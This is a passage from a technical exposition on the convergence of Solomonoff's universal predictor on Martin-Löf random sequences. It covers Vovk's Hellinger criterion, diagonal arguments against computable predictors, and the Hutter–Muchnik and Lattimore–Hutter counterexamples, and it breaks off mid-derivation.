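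Vovk's proof for on-sequence forecasts takes only a few lines. Let rₜ be the ratio of P's forecast to Q's for the symbol that occurs at step t, and let R be a third predictor that always announces the average of the two forecasts. R is computable, so M dominates it. Along a sequence that is random for both P and Q, M stays below a constant times each of them, and hence so does R. The ratio R/P is the product of the factors (1 + 1/rₜ)/2, and R/Q is the product of the factors (1 + rₜ)/2. Multiplying the two products gives a third that also stays bounded, with factors

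(2 + rₜ + 1/rₜ)/4 = 1 + (rₜ − 1)²/(4rₜ).

Every factor is at least 1, so the product can stay bounded only if the sum of (rₜ − 1)² is finite. For example, when one forecast is at least twice the other, the factor for that step is at least 1.125. If the product never exceeds 1,000, there are at most 58 such steps.

*Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) uses the same averaging predictor to bound the squared differences between the forecasts. Vovk replaces the average with the normalized geometric mean to cover the off-sequence symbols, and Hutter and Muchnik later borrowed this mean for their exponential bound. With it, the Hellinger sum between P and Q is at most ln 2 times the sum of the sequence's two deficiencies, plus a constant.

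The converse also holds. Suppose that ω is random for P and that Q gives positive probability to every initial segment of ω. Then ω is random for Q exactly when the Hellinger sum between P and Q along ω is finite. The difficult case in the proof is a symbol to which P gives far more probability than Q does. Vovk modifies Q's forecasts for such symbols and shows that these symbols occur only finitely often along ω.

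For example, let P and Q be sources of independent coin flips, where P is fair and Q gives heads a probability of ½ + 1/(4t) on flip t. The distance at step t is about 1/(16t²) and the sum is about 0.1, so P and Q have exactly the same random sequences. If Q's excess over ½ is 1/(4√t) instead, the distances are about 1/(16t). Their sum is only about 0.9 after a million flips, but it grows without limit, so no sequence is random for both coins. In general, two computable sources of independent trials whose probabilities stay away from zero share either all their random sequences or none. *Mutual Dimension and Random Sequences* (2016) states this rule, which goes back to a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani.

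In the second case Q's forecasts still approach ½ on every sequence, so a predictor can converge on all the random sequences of a source even if none of them is random for the predictor. Vovk's criterion therefore requires the sum to be finite, which convergence alone does not guarantee. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* also characterizes randomness using finite sums, but of KL divergences, and its result is a global counterpart to Vovk's theorem.

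### Where the proof fails for M

M dominates every computable μ, and its expected Hellinger sum has the same bound, ln(1/w). But the proof fails for M at the step where the program must compute hₜ, because M's forecasts are ratios of numbers that can only be approximated from below.

Suppose the lower bounds found so far are 0.10 for M(x), 0.04 for M(x0) and 0.06 for M(x1). The estimated probability that a 1 follows x is then 0.6, and the distance from a fair coin is about 0.01. If the bounds for M(x) and M(x0) later rise to 0.12 and 0.06, while the bound for M(x1) stays the same, the estimate falls to 0.5 and the distance to zero. A running total of these distances may therefore seem to pass a threshold and later turn out to be below it. A Martin-Löf test cannot remove a string from a list, so if the program keeps every string that ever seemed to qualify, the strings on list k may have a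 total probability above 2⁻ᵏ.

Vovk's proof fails for a similar reason. It relies on M dominating the intermediate predictor R, but M may not dominate R if R is built from M's own forecasts and is not lower semicomputable.

A better way of approximating M's forecasts cannot repair the first proof either, because the forecasts are not lower semicomputable. Jan Leike and Hutter proved this, and Sterkenburg gives a short argument. If the forecasts were lower semicomputable, a program could write 1s until its rising lower bound on M's probability of another 1 exceeded ½, then write a 0, and repeat. Each wait would end, because M converges on every computable sequence, including the one that continues with 1s forever. The resulting sequence would therefore be computable. But M would give a 1 a probability above ½ just before each of the infinitely many 0s, so it would not converge on this sequence,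 contradicting its convergence on every computable sequence.

### Every computable predictor misses a computable pattern

Computable predictors avoid this difficulty but cannot be universal. Given a computable predictor, Putnam's diagonal argument builds a specific pattern that the predictor never learns. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) starts the sequence with a 0 and appends another 0 whenever the forecast is exactly ½.

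The diagonal sequence can be a very simple pattern. After n bits, k of which were 1s, Laplace's rule predicts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). On every random sequence of a coin with a fixed computable bias, this forecast converges to the true probability. But the rule's diagonal sequence is 010101…, since it gives a 1 probability less than ½ after each 0 and exactly ½ after each 1. On this sequence, the rule never gives the correct bit a probability above ½.

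*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) turns the argument into a numerical bound. The program calculates each forecast to within 1/8 and appends a bit to which the predictor gives at most 5/8. The first n bits then have a probability of at most (5/8)ⁿ under the predictor, but at least a fixed weight w under a mixture of all computable sequences. The KL divergence of the predictor from this mixture over n steps is therefore at least

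w · n · log₂(8/5) − 1 bits.

For w = 2⁻¹⁰ and a million steps, this comes to about 661 bits. The result applies to a single predictor that has to work for all n and all computable sequences. It does not rule out using a different predictor for each n, or one for a restricted class of sources.

One could add the missed sequence to the predictor by mixing the two with equal weights. The new predictor dominates the old one and learns the missed sequence, but it fails on a diagonal sequence of its own. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) stresses that no computable predictor can compete with every other one, however it is built, so the obstacle is not just the difficulty of listing all computable predictors.

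### How fast a general predictor converges

Since no computable predictor is best, Miyabe (2025), in *Rate of Convergence of Computable Predictions*, compares computable predictors with one another. Miyabe calls a measure ξ *more general* than ν if ξ dominates ν, and proves that this holds if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every source μ, the expected total KL divergence of ξ from μ is at most c plus that of ν.

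If ν ≤ C·ξ, then c = ln C works, because the expected total error is the average of ln(μ/ξ). For the other direction, take any string σ and let the source be ν conditioned on the sequence beginning with σ. On this source, ν's total error is ln(1/ν(σ)), since ν makes no further errors after σ. The total error of ξ is at least its error on σ, which is ln(1/ξ(σ)). If ξ's total exceeds ν's by at most c, then ν(σ) ≤ eᶜ·ξ(σ), which is dominance. Requiring only that ξ's total error be finite wherever ν's is finite would be weaker, because dominance needs the same constant for all sources.

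Miyabe's main theorem limits how fast sufficiently general computable predictors can converge. For every computable source μ there is a computable measure ν such that, for every computable ξ that dominates ν, the expected total KL divergence of ξ from μ is finite and is a Martin-Löf random number, meaning that its binary digits form a random sequence for a fair coin. A program can approximate this total from below by adding up the expected errors step by step, but it cannot compute how much remains. If the error remaining after step n had a computable bound that tended to zero, a program could calculate the total to any precision, and a computable number is not random. The remaining error therefore has no such bound, so it does not stay below a multiple of 1/n, or even of 1/log log n.

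The slow errors come from the way ν is constructed. For each n, Miyabe takes a hypothesis that agrees with μ for n steps, then breaks from it and continues along a single predetermined sequence. These hypotheses receive weights zₙ whose sum s is a random number below 1, and μ receives the remaining weight 1 − s. The measure ν is computable although s is not, because at step n every hypothesis that breaks later still agrees with μ. With probability one, data from μ eventually refute each of these hypotheses, and the total error is ln(1/(1 − s)). At any step, an unknown amount of weight remains on hypotheses whose breaks are still to come. A more general predictor has to allow for these breaks too, and its additional error cannot make the total nonrandom.

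A specialized predictor can converge much faster. For example, a mixture of a fair coin and a coin with 90 percent heads has an expected remaining error that shrinks exponentially when the fair coin produces the data. Sufficiently general predictors all converge at essentially the same rate, in that the ratio of any two such predictors' remaining errors tends to a positive constant. Even when convergence is slow, the expected total error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight the predictor gives the source, so a weight of ½ limits it to about 0.69.

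For a computable deterministic sequence, Miyabe also estimates the error at each step. A sufficiently general predictor assigns the wrong bit at step n a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is now the length of the shortest program that prints n within a computable time limit. The error is therefore larger at steps with short descriptions, as it is for M, where the programs have no time limit.

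### Whether computable approximations agree

One objection to Solomonoff's theory is that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that the predictions of different versions converge with probability one. Another objection is that M is incomputable, so people who want to use the theory in practice have to replace M with a computable approximation. Defenders reply that such approximations exist. Neth's dilemma is that defenders cannot rely on both replies at once, because the approximations need not converge with one another.

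Let p and p′ be two computable approximations, both proper measures. By Putnam's argument, p gives probability zero to some computable sequence, but p′ may give that sequence positive probability. If it does, a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that p′ gives positive probability to *polarization*, in which conditioning both measures on the same data brings them toward maximal disagreement about the future. For example, let p be a fair coin and let p′ give half its weight to the fair coin and half to the sequence 000…. Under p′, the probability that only zeros appear is ½. If that happens, p′ becomes nearly certain that the zeros will continue forever, while p still gives every further bit a probability of ½.

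By Vovk's theorem, two computable approximations that both dominate the source converge to it on each of its random sequences, and therefore to each other. In the example, p and p′ agree in the long run if a fair coin produces the data. We can rely on this only if we know that both approximations dominate the source, and Neth regards any such requirement as a substantive assumption beyond computability. One could admit only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, but they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance.

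Neth also considers the reply that the approximations are only tools for calculation and that a person's actual probabilities are those of M. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that a person or a machine can have an incomputable prior, since it seems plausible that a physical agent can only represent and act on a computable one. Whether an agent can have an incomputable prior depends on what it means to have a prior, which Neth leaves open. The lack of guaranteed agreement is not a new problem for people who regard a prior as an expression of personal assumptions.

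Sterkenburg accepts Neth's argument and thinks the advice to approximate M has almost no content, because every computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and computation limits. Running the approximation for longer as more data arrive does not restore universality. If a program can determine when to stop calculating and output a forecast, the whole procedure is again a computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence. If no program can determine this, Sterkenburg argues, there is no effective method for obtaining the forecasts.

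## Hutter and Muchnik's random sequence on which a universal predictor does not converge

Computable predictors that dominate the source converge on each of its random sequences, but the proofs do not carry over to M. For several years researchers believed that M had the same property, because Li and Vitányi had published a proof. In 2003 Hutter found a gap in it. A year later Hutter and Muchnik showed that no proof can work for all universal predictors. They constructed a universal semimeasure whose forecasts do not converge to ½ on a particular sequence that is random for a fair coin.

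### The gap in the published proof

Li and Vitányi's theorem appeared in the 1997 edition of their textbook and again in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2000). It is about a computable measure μ that gives every string a positive probability. The first part is Gács's theorem that M's forecasts converge in ratio with probability one. The second part is that the sequences on which they converge are "precisely the μ-random sequences".

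As in Gács's proof, the gambler's capital M/μ has a finite limit with probability one. Let A be the set of sequences on which this limit exists. The proof then treats A as the set of μ-random sequences, but randomness only guarantees that the capital stays bounded, which does not imply that it has a limit. Both sets have probability one, but the proof does not show that they are equal.

In the same paper, Vitányi and Li consider a sequence of decimal digits in which the digits of π alternate with digits drawn at random. They conclude that the probability M assigns to the next digit tends to 1 for the digits of π and to 1/10 for the random digits. This is correct with probability one over the random draws, but it does not follow for every sequence whose drawn digits pass all effective tests of randomness.

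Hutter (2003) described the gap in a two-page note, *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, and offered 128 euros for a solution. Hutter also listed two smaller faults. The theorem has to require that the predicted symbols continue the sequence, since off-sequence ratios can diverge. Li and Vitányi also gave no argument for the converse, that a sequence is random if M converges on it.

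Vovk's criterion would settle the question if M were a computable measure, because every sequence is random for M in the sense of Levin's inequality. Hutter saw no obvious way to extend the criterion to M itself.

### Why dominance cannot decide the question

The proofs of convergence with probability one use only the fact that M dominates μ. In *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* (2003), Hutter studied much smaller mixtures, for which everything can be calculated, and showed that dominance alone is not enough to prove convergence on every random sequence.

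Hutter generalized the definition of randomness. Let ξ be a mixture of some class of hypotheses that includes μ. A sequence is *μ/ξ-random* if ξ never exceeds a constant times μ along it. When ξ is M, this is Martin-Löf randomness. When ξ mixes only a few hypotheses, the condition is weaker, because a gambler who bets according to ξ can exploit only the patterns that those hypotheses describe.

Take two coins, one of which gives a 1 with probability ¼ and the other with probability ¾. Give each a weight of ½, and let the data be 0101…. The mixture then behaves as follows:

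| Data so far | Weight of the ¼ coin | Mixture's probability of a 1 next | Mixture's probability of the data, divided by the ¼ coin's |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 010 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 2/3 |

Each 0 triples the odds in favor of the first coin, and the 1 that follows reverses the change. The forecast therefore alternates between ½ and 3/8 forever and never comes near ¼. Yet the last column never exceeds 1, so the data are random for the ¼ coin relative to this mixture. They are also random for the ¾ coin, since the corresponding ratio alternates between 1 and 2, and no forecast could converge to both ¼ and ¾.

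The sequence 0101… is random only in Hutter's generalized sense. A short program prints it, so the ratio of M's probability to either coin's probability grows without limit along it. Half of its digits are 1s, whereas a Martin-Löf random sequence for the ¼ coin has 1s at a quarter of its places. The example therefore does not answer the question about M, but it shows that a mixture can dominate the true source, keep a bounded ratio to it along a sequence, and still fail to converge there.

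Hutter's theorem covers any countable class of coins with fixed biases. If the biases are *dense*, meaning every interval between 0 and 1 contains one, the mixture converges on every sequence that is random relative to it. If the class has a *gap*, meaning two biases with no other bias between them, the mixture does not converge on at least one such sequence.

In the dense case, the mixture includes a coin with a bias at or very near any share of 1s that the data could show. Suppose the true coin gives a 1 with probability ¼, but the share of 1s keeps returning to 0.4. If 400 of the first 1,000 flips are 1s, a coin with bias 0.4 gives the data more than 10²³ times the probability that the true coin does, and this factor grows exponentially with the number of flips. The ratio of the mixture's probability to the true coin's is then unbounded, so the data are not random relative to the mixture.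 On a random sequence, the share of 1s must therefore tend to ¼. The weight of every other coin then tends to 0, and the forecast tends to ¼.

If the class has a gap between two biases, both coins can keep substantial weight forever. Coins with biases ¼ and ½ fit the data equally well when the share of 1s is ln 1.5/ln 3, or about 36.9 percent. A coin with a bias of 0.369 would fit best, but the class does not contain one. The 1s can be arranged so that their number after n flips is always within one of 0.369n. The probabilities that the two coins give the data then stay within a factor of three of each other, so with equal initial weights each coin keeps a weight of at least ¼, and the forecast remains between 0.31 and 0.44. Adding more coins outside the gap makes no difference in the long run, because they fit a share of 36.9 percent worse than these two and their weights shrink exponentially.

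This sequence is also far more regular than chance would make it. In n flips of a real coin, the number of 1s fluctuates by order √n, which would eventually end any such balance.

Both mixtures dominate every hypothesis in their class, so dominance alone is not enough to prove that M converges on all random sequences. Hutter points out that M's membership in the class it mixes is not enough either, since some mixtures with this property converge on all random sequences and others do not. A proof would have to use some further feature of the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and Hutter thought a suitable notion of denseness might provide it.

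### The sequence α

Hutter and Muchnik answered the question by constructing a sequence from M itself. The source is the fair coin λ, and the sequence, α, grows one bit at a time. Let x be the first n − 1 bits. The next bit is

- 0 if M(x0) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ,
- 1 otherwise.

For example, suppose M(0) = 0.55. This is more than ½, so the first bit is 1. If M(10) = 0.20, which is below ¼, the second bit is 0. If M(100) = 0.13, just above ⅛, the third bit is 1, and α begins with 101.

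The rule ensures that M never gives an initial part of α more than its true probability. To see this, suppose that M(x) ≤ 2^(−(n−1)) holds for the first n − 1 bits, as it does at the start, where M is at most 1. If the next bit is 0, the bound for n bits holds by definition. If it is 1, then M(x0) is above 2⁻ⁿ. Since M is a semimeasure, M(x1) is at most M(x) − M(x0), which is less than 2^(−(n−1)) − 2⁻ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ. So in both cases

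M(α₁…αₙ) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ = λ(α₁…αₙ).

This is Levin's inequality with the constant 1, so α is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, with randomness deficiency at most zero. A gambler who starts with one unit and bets according to M never has more than one unit along α.

Hutter and Muchnik describe α as, in a sense, the leftmost random sequence. All sequences can be drawn as paths down a tree, with 0 leading left and 1 leading right. Any path to the left of α first departs from it by taking a 0 where α has a 1, and at that 0, M exceeds 2⁻ⁿ. So α is the leftmost path on which the gambler's capital never exceeds one unit. Some random sequences lie further left, but on each of them the capital exceeds one unit at some point.

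No program can compute α, but a program can approximate it from below. The program calculates better and better lower bounds on M and applies the rule to the current bounds at each stage. With the numbers above, the approximations begin with 0 as long as the lower bound on M(0) is at most ½. Once the bound passes ½, the first bit changes to 1 and stays there. A later bit can change from 1 back to 0, but only if an earlier bit changes from 0 to 1. For example, the first three bits might go through 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. Read as binary numbers, these values always increase, so the first n bits change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, and α is therefore limit-computable.

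Because the approximations move only to the right, they never pass α. If the bit after x in α is 0, no approximation begins with x1, because every sequence that begins with x1 lies to the right of α. If the bit after x is 1, earlier approximations may well have begun with x0. A program that reads the approximations therefore receives information about α, though it cannot determine at any stage whether the current bits are final. Both proofs use a semimeasure that gains weight on strings as the approximations reach or pass them.

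In a footnote, Hutter and Muchnik mention a simpler construction, in which the next bit is 0 if M's forecast M(0|x) is at most ½ and 1 otherwise. This is Putnam's diagonal sequence with M as the predictor. M gives each bit a probability of at most ½, so the sequence is random and the gambler's capital never rises along it. Dominance keeps the capital above a positive constant, so it converges to a positive limit. M's on-sequence forecasts therefore converge to ½, and the sequence can't be used to show non-convergence. The fixed threshold 2⁻ⁿ is also easier to check. A program can confirm that M(x0) is above the threshold by raising a lower bound on M(x0), whereas M(0|x) is a quotient whose estimates can both rise and fall.

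### One of two universal predictors must fail

The first of the two proofs starts with an arbitrary universal semimeasure M and its sequence α. It mixes M with a semimeasure whose ratio to the fair-coin measure oscillates along α, so that the mixture does not converge on α if M does.

To describe the oscillation, Hutter and Muchnik define a *supermartingale*, a function r that gives the capital of a gambler whose expected capital never rises. For a fair coin, this means that r(x) is at least the average of r(x0) and r(x1). They set the values as follows:

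- If x has an even number of bits, r(x) is 1 if some approximation to α begins with x, and 0 otherwise.
- If x has an odd number of bits, r(x) is the average of r(x0) and r(x1).

A program can approximate r from below by starting with zeros everywhere and raising a string's value when an approximation reaches it. r is also a supermartingale. At odd lengths, the supermartingale requirement holds by definition. At even lengths, a string that some approximation reaches has the value 1, and the values of its extensions cannot exceed 1. If no approximation reaches a string, none reaches its extensions, so the string and its extensions all have the value 0.

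Suppose α begins with 10, and the first two bits of the approximations were 00 and then 10. Then r(00) and r(10) are 1, while r(01) and r(11) are 0. Along α, the capital starts at 1, falls to ½ after the first bit and returns to 1 after the second. If α instead begins with 01 and the approximations went from 00 to 01, the capital stays at 1 through both bits.

The capital r is 1 after every even number of bits of α. Just before an even-numbered bit, it is ½ if that bit is 0, because no approximation ever takes the other branch. Since α is random, half of its even-numbered bits are 0s, so r falls to ½ and returns to 1 infinitely often. Each fall and recovery takes two steps, and together these steps make up at least half of the sequence.

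Let q be the semimeasure r·λ and let M′ = ½(M + q). M′ is lower semicomputable and at least half of M on every string, so it is universal. Let R be the ratio of M to λ along α. Then the ratio of M′ to λ along α is ½(R + r).

Suppose that M's forecasts converge to ½ along α. The quotient of successive values of R then tends to 1, and because R never exceeds 1, R itself changes less and less from one step to the next. But r keeps jumping. When r rises from ½ to 1, the ratio for M′ grows by a factor close to

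(R + 1)/(R + ½),

which is at least 4/3 because R is at most 1. M′ must then give the next bit a probability of at least about 2/3, where the true probability is ½. One step earlier, when r falls from 1 to ½, the factor is at most about ¾, so M′ gives the bit a probability of at most about 3/8. The forecasts of M′ therefore do not converge.

It follows that at least one of the universal semimeasures M and M′ does not converge on the random sequence α. The proof is non-constructive because it does not determine which one.

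The same argument works if M′ is proportional to M + γq for any γ above zero, however small. With γ = 0.01 and a convergent M, the forecasts of M′ are still at least about 0.502 at the places where r rises. The error is only a quarter of a percentage point, but it does not shrink to zero. So if a universal semimeasure converges on its own sequence α, an arbitrarily small change to it is enough to destroy convergence there.

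### A predictor that errs at a quarter of all steps

The second proof, which Hutter and Muchnik published first, specifies the predictor that fails. It uses a semimeasure ν, where ν(x) is the probability that a sequence of fair coin flips begins with x and lies to the left of α.

To approximate ν from below, a program takes the first t bits of the current approximation to α and assigns weight 2⁻ᵗ to each t-bit string to their left. The approximations to α move only to the right, so a string's weight never decreases. ν is therefore lower semicomputable, although α is not computable.

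At every place where α reads 01, ν forecasts the 0 with certainty. The following tree shows an α that begins with 1001, where the third and fourth bits are 0 and 1:

```
                         10
                    /          \
               100                101
             /     \              right of α: ν = 0
        1000        1001
   left of α:       α continues here
    ν = 1/16
```

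ν gives the string 101 no probability, because all its extensions lie to the right of α. All of ν(10) therefore belongs to 100, so after 10, ν predicts a 0 with probability 1. The bit of α after 100 is 1, so everything that begins with 1000 lies to the left of α, and ν(10) is at least 1/16. M(10) is at most 1/4 by the construction of α, so ν(10) is at least a quarter of M(10).

The same holds wherever 01 occurs in α. Let x be the bits before this pair, and let the 0 be bit n. Then ν(x) = ν(x0) ≥ 2^(−n−1) and M(x) ≤ 2^(−n+1), so M(x) ≤ 4·ν(x).

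Since ν itself is not universal, Hutter and Muchnik combine it with any universal semimeasure M:

M′ = (1 − γ)·ν + γ·M.

M′ dominates M with the weight γ, so it is universal. At a place where α reads 01, its forecast for the 0 satisfies

M′(0|x) ≥ (1 − γ)·ν(x) / ((1 − γ)·ν(x) + γ·M(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)/(1 + 3γ).

With γ = 1/9, the right-hand side is 2/3. The true probability is 1/2, so the forecast is too high by at least 1/6. In a random sequence of fair coin flips, the pair 01 starts at a quarter of all positions. So about 250,000 of the first million forecasts are wrong by at least 1/6, and the proportion does not fall later.

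The bound exceeds ½ for every γ below 1/5. With γ = 0.01 it is 0.96, so a universal predictor can predict the outcome of a fair coin flip with near certainty at a quarter of all steps, forever. Each of these steps adds at least 0.028 to the Hellinger sum in Solomonoff's theorem, so the total error is infinite. The theorem allows this because the single sequence α has probability zero.

All of these confident forecasts are correct, since a 0 does follow. If they made a gambler who bets according to M′ rich, α would not be random, but ν loses at the 1s what it gains at the 0s. Let β be the number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the bits of α after step n. Then ν gives the first n bits a probability of β·2⁻ⁿ. If bit n is a 1, ν gave it a probability of only β/(1 + β), which is below ½. So ν leans toward 0 at every step of α. The capital of a gambler who bets according to ν doubles when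 a 0 comes, and when a 1 comes it shrinks by a factor that depends on all the later bits. This capital always equals β, so it never reaches one unit.

The same holds for M′, because M′ is a weighted average of ν and M, and both give the first n bits of α a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. This means α has a randomness deficiency of at most zero even when M′ itself is the test. The errors in M′'s predictions of individual bits cancel when the predictions are multiplied together, so M′ also never gives the data less than a fixed fraction of their true probability.

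In Bayesian terms, M′ gives a high prior weight to ν, the hypothesis that the data are drawn uniformly from the sequences to the left of α. As in the example with two coins, the data never decide between ν and the fair coin λ. They never rule out ν, because every initial part of α has continuations to the left of α. They also don't favor ν over λ, because the ratio of ν to λ is β, which keeps fluctuating between 0 and 1. This cannot happen with a computable measure that dominates the fair coin, but ν is not computable.

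The constructive proof needs a weight of more than 4/5 on ν to guarantee that the forecast is above ½. The non-constructive proof works with any positive weight on q, but it does not establish whether the original predictor or the altered one fails to converge.

### Sources other than a fair coin

Hutter and Muchnik needed only one source for their theorem and chose the fair coin. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends both proofs to every computable source whose probabilities for the next bit always lie between ε and 1 − ε, for some fixed ε > 0. These sources include loaded coins and also many processes with memory, because the probabilities may depend on past bits in any computable way.

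The main change is that the next bit of α after x is 0 if M(x0) ≤ μ(x0), and 1 otherwise. If M(x) ≤ μ(x) and the next bit is 1, then M(x1) ≤ M(x) − M(x0) < μ(x) − μ(x0) = μ(x1). So M never exceeds μ along α, which makes α random for μ.

The constructive argument also shows how the size of the error depends on the source. For a coin that gives 0 with probability ¾, let ν be the part of μ to the left of α. If α continues with 01 after the prefix x, then x00 lies to the left of α, so ν(x) is at least (¾)² = 9/16 of μ(x), and μ(x) is at least M(x). With γ = 1/9, M′ therefore gives the 0 after x a probability of at least 0.81, compared with the true probability of 0.75.

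Some restriction on the source is necessary, because if a source produces a single computable sequence with certainty, that sequence is the source's only random sequence, and M converges on it. Saarinen's condition excludes such sources by requiring that both bits remain possible at every step, with probabilities that do not tend to zero.

### Convergence on sequences that are not random

The other half of Li and Vitányi's theorem, that M's forecasts converge to μ's only on μ-random sequences, is also wrong. Hutter and Muchnik state that for every universal semimeasure M, there is a computable measure μ and a non-μ-random sequence on which the ratio of M's on-sequence forecasts to μ's tends to 1.

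They leave out the proof, but a simple example is enough. Let a source produce a 1 at step n with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever came before, and consider the sequence 000…. The probability of n zeros is the product

½ · ⅔ · ¾ · … · n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

This probability tends to zero, while M gives n zeros at least a fixed positive probability, because a short program prints them. The gambler's capital therefore grows at least in proportion to n, so 000… is not random for this source, which produces infinitely many 1s with probability one.

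M's forecasts nevertheless converge to the true probabilities on this sequence. The true probability of another 0 is n/(n + 1), which tends to 1, and M's probability of another 0 also tends to 1 because the sequence is computable. The capital grows through the small differences between the two forecasts. They approach 1 at different speeds, because the true probabilities of a 1 add up to infinity while M's have a finite sum.

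### Which universal predictors fail

Hutter and Muchnik proved only that some universal semimeasures fail to converge on a random sequence. The predictor in the constructive proof is also artificial, since nobody forecasting data would give more than four fifths of the initial weight to a hypothesis about the left side of α. One could therefore suspect that a more natural choice of M would avoid the failure.

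The non-constructive proof weakens this suspicion, since it shows that even if one universal semimeasure converged on all random sequences, others arbitrarily close to it would not. The proof does not rule out the existence of one that does. Hutter and Muchnik expected any such semimeasure to have interesting additional structure.

They had a precedent for a property that depends on the choice of M. Most results about Kolmogorov complexity hold for every universal machine, but in 2002 Muchnik and Positselsky found an exception involving the set of all pairs (x, n) for which x has a program of at most n bits. For some universal machines but not others, one can decide whether any given program halts by asking a list of questions, fixed in advance, about which pairs are in this set.

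Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, recalls that the gap in the textbook proof was found "quite unexpectedly", and lists as still open whether any universal semimeasure converges on all random sequences. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, proved that no universal mixture does.

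## Lattimore and Hutter's proof that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence

Lattimore and Hutter proved that for every universal mixture M there is a sequence, random for a fair coin, on which M's forecasts do not converge to ½. If some mixture's forecasts had converged on every random sequence, that would have justified preferring it to other mixtures.

The theorem holds for any weights that a program can approximate from below, as long as every lower semicomputable semimeasure has a positive weight. It also applies to the version of M that feeds coin flips to a universal machine, because the two constructions produce the same class of functions (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011, *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*). Choosing a different universal machine therefore does not prevent the failure.

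The proof uses Hutter and Muchnik's sequence α. If x is the first n − 1 bits of α, the n-th bit is 0 if M(x0) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ and 1 otherwise. Each mixture M has its own α, so the theorem does not provide a single sequence on which all mixtures fail.

### Probability that M loses along α

Lattimore and Hutter start with an easier theorem, that the sum of M's forecasts for the two possible next symbols does not tend to 1 along α.

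The proof uses a semimeasure τ that copies M on some strings and is zero on the rest. Call a 1 at position n of a string *justified* if M(y0) > 2⁻ⁿ, where y is the part of the string before that 1. This is the condition under which α continues with a 1. Then

τ(x) = M(x) if every 1 in x is justified, and τ(x) = 0 otherwise.

A program can approximate τ(x) from below. It keeps the value at zero until its lower bounds on M show that every 1 in x is justified, and then it outputs its lower bound on M(x). τ is also a semimeasure. If x contains an unjustified 1, so do all its extensions, and τ is zero on all of them. Otherwise τ(x) = M(x), and the semimeasure inequality for M carries over to τ because τ never exceeds M.

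Every 1 in α is justified, so τ equals M on every initial part of α. Where α has a 0 after the bits x, a 1 would be unjustified, so τ(x1) = 0. The probability that M gives to x1 is lost rather than moved to x0. A program could move it only after establishing that M(x0) will never exceed 2⁻ⁿ, and lower bounds cannot establish this.

Since M is a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, τ is one of its components. This is not circular, because the list of components is complete from the start and includes functions whose programs approximate M. The probability that M loses after x is the weighted sum of what its components lose, and no component loses a negative amount. Where α has a 0, M therefore loses at least τ's weight w(τ) times what τ loses:

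M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1) ≥ w(τ)·(M(x) − M(x0)) ≥ w(τ)·M(x1).

For example, suppose x has two bits, M(x) = 0.20 and M(x0) = 0.11. The next bit of α is 0 because 0.11 is below ⅛. τ loses 0.09, so if w(τ) were 0.1, M would lose at least 0.009.

To turn this into a fixed bound, note that the fair coin λ is also a component, so M(x1) ≥ w(λ)·2⁻ⁿ. By the construction of α, M(x) is at most 2^(−n+1). Dividing the inequality by M(x) gives

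1 − M(0|x) − M(1|x) ≥ ½·w(τ)·w(λ).

The bound does not depend on n. With w(τ) = 2⁻²⁰ and w(λ) = 2⁻⁵, M loses at least 2⁻²⁶ of its probability, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, at every 0 in α. Half of the bits of α are 0s, so this happens at half of all steps, forever. At each of these steps, at least one of M's two forecasts is too low by at least 2⁻²⁷.

Solomonoff's theorem implies that, for any computable source, the sum of M's forecasts for 0 and 1 approaches 1 with probability one. On α the sum does not approach 1, so M does not come to behave like a proper measure there. τ and M give the data from α the same probability, so the posterior weight of τ always equals its prior weight, even though τ loses about as much probability at each 0 as M gives to a 1.

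### Why on-sequence forecasts need a separate proof

The lost probability could come entirely from the symbols that do not occur. M might give each bit of α a probability close to ½ and give the other bit less. The easier theorem therefore does not rule out on-sequence convergence.

If we try to repair the loss by rescaling the two forecasts to sum to 1, as Solomonoff did in 1978, the original and rescaled forecasts still cannot both converge to ½ on the bits of α. If M(0|x) tends to ½ at the 0s of α, then by the inequality the sum of M's forecasts there is at most about 1 − w(τ)/2. Dividing ½ by this sum gives at least about ½ + w(τ)/4, so the rescaled forecast for the 0 stays too high.

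The on-sequence theorem shows that M itself fails. Its proof assumes, for contradiction, that M's on-sequence forecasts converge to ½ on α. It then constructs a second universal mixture whose forecasts for certain 1s are too high, and uses the places where this happens to describe α in fewer bits than a random sequence allows.

### A mixture that overestimates 1s

Lattimore and Hutter use the component ν from Hutter and Muchnik's constructive proof, where ν(x) is the probability that a sequence of fair coin flips begins with x and lies to the left of α. They look at the probabilities ν gives to 1s, whereas the earlier proof used the places where ν predicts a 0 with certainty. At each 1 in α, ν gives the 1 a probability below ½. If that 1 is the last in a run of 1s, the probability is below ⅓.

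Let w be the weight of ν in M, and remove half of this component:

M̄(x) = M(x) − ½·w·ν(x).

M̄ is still a universal mixture, because ν keeps a positive weight and all the other weights stay the same. Since ν underestimates the 1s in α, removing part of its weight raises the mixture's forecast for them, just as removing a below-average value raises an average.

To calculate the effect, let the last 1 of a run be at position n, after the bits x. Suppose first that M(1|x) is exactly ½. Then M̄(1|x) exceeds ½ by

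(¼·w·ν(x) − ½·w·ν(x1)) / M̄(x),

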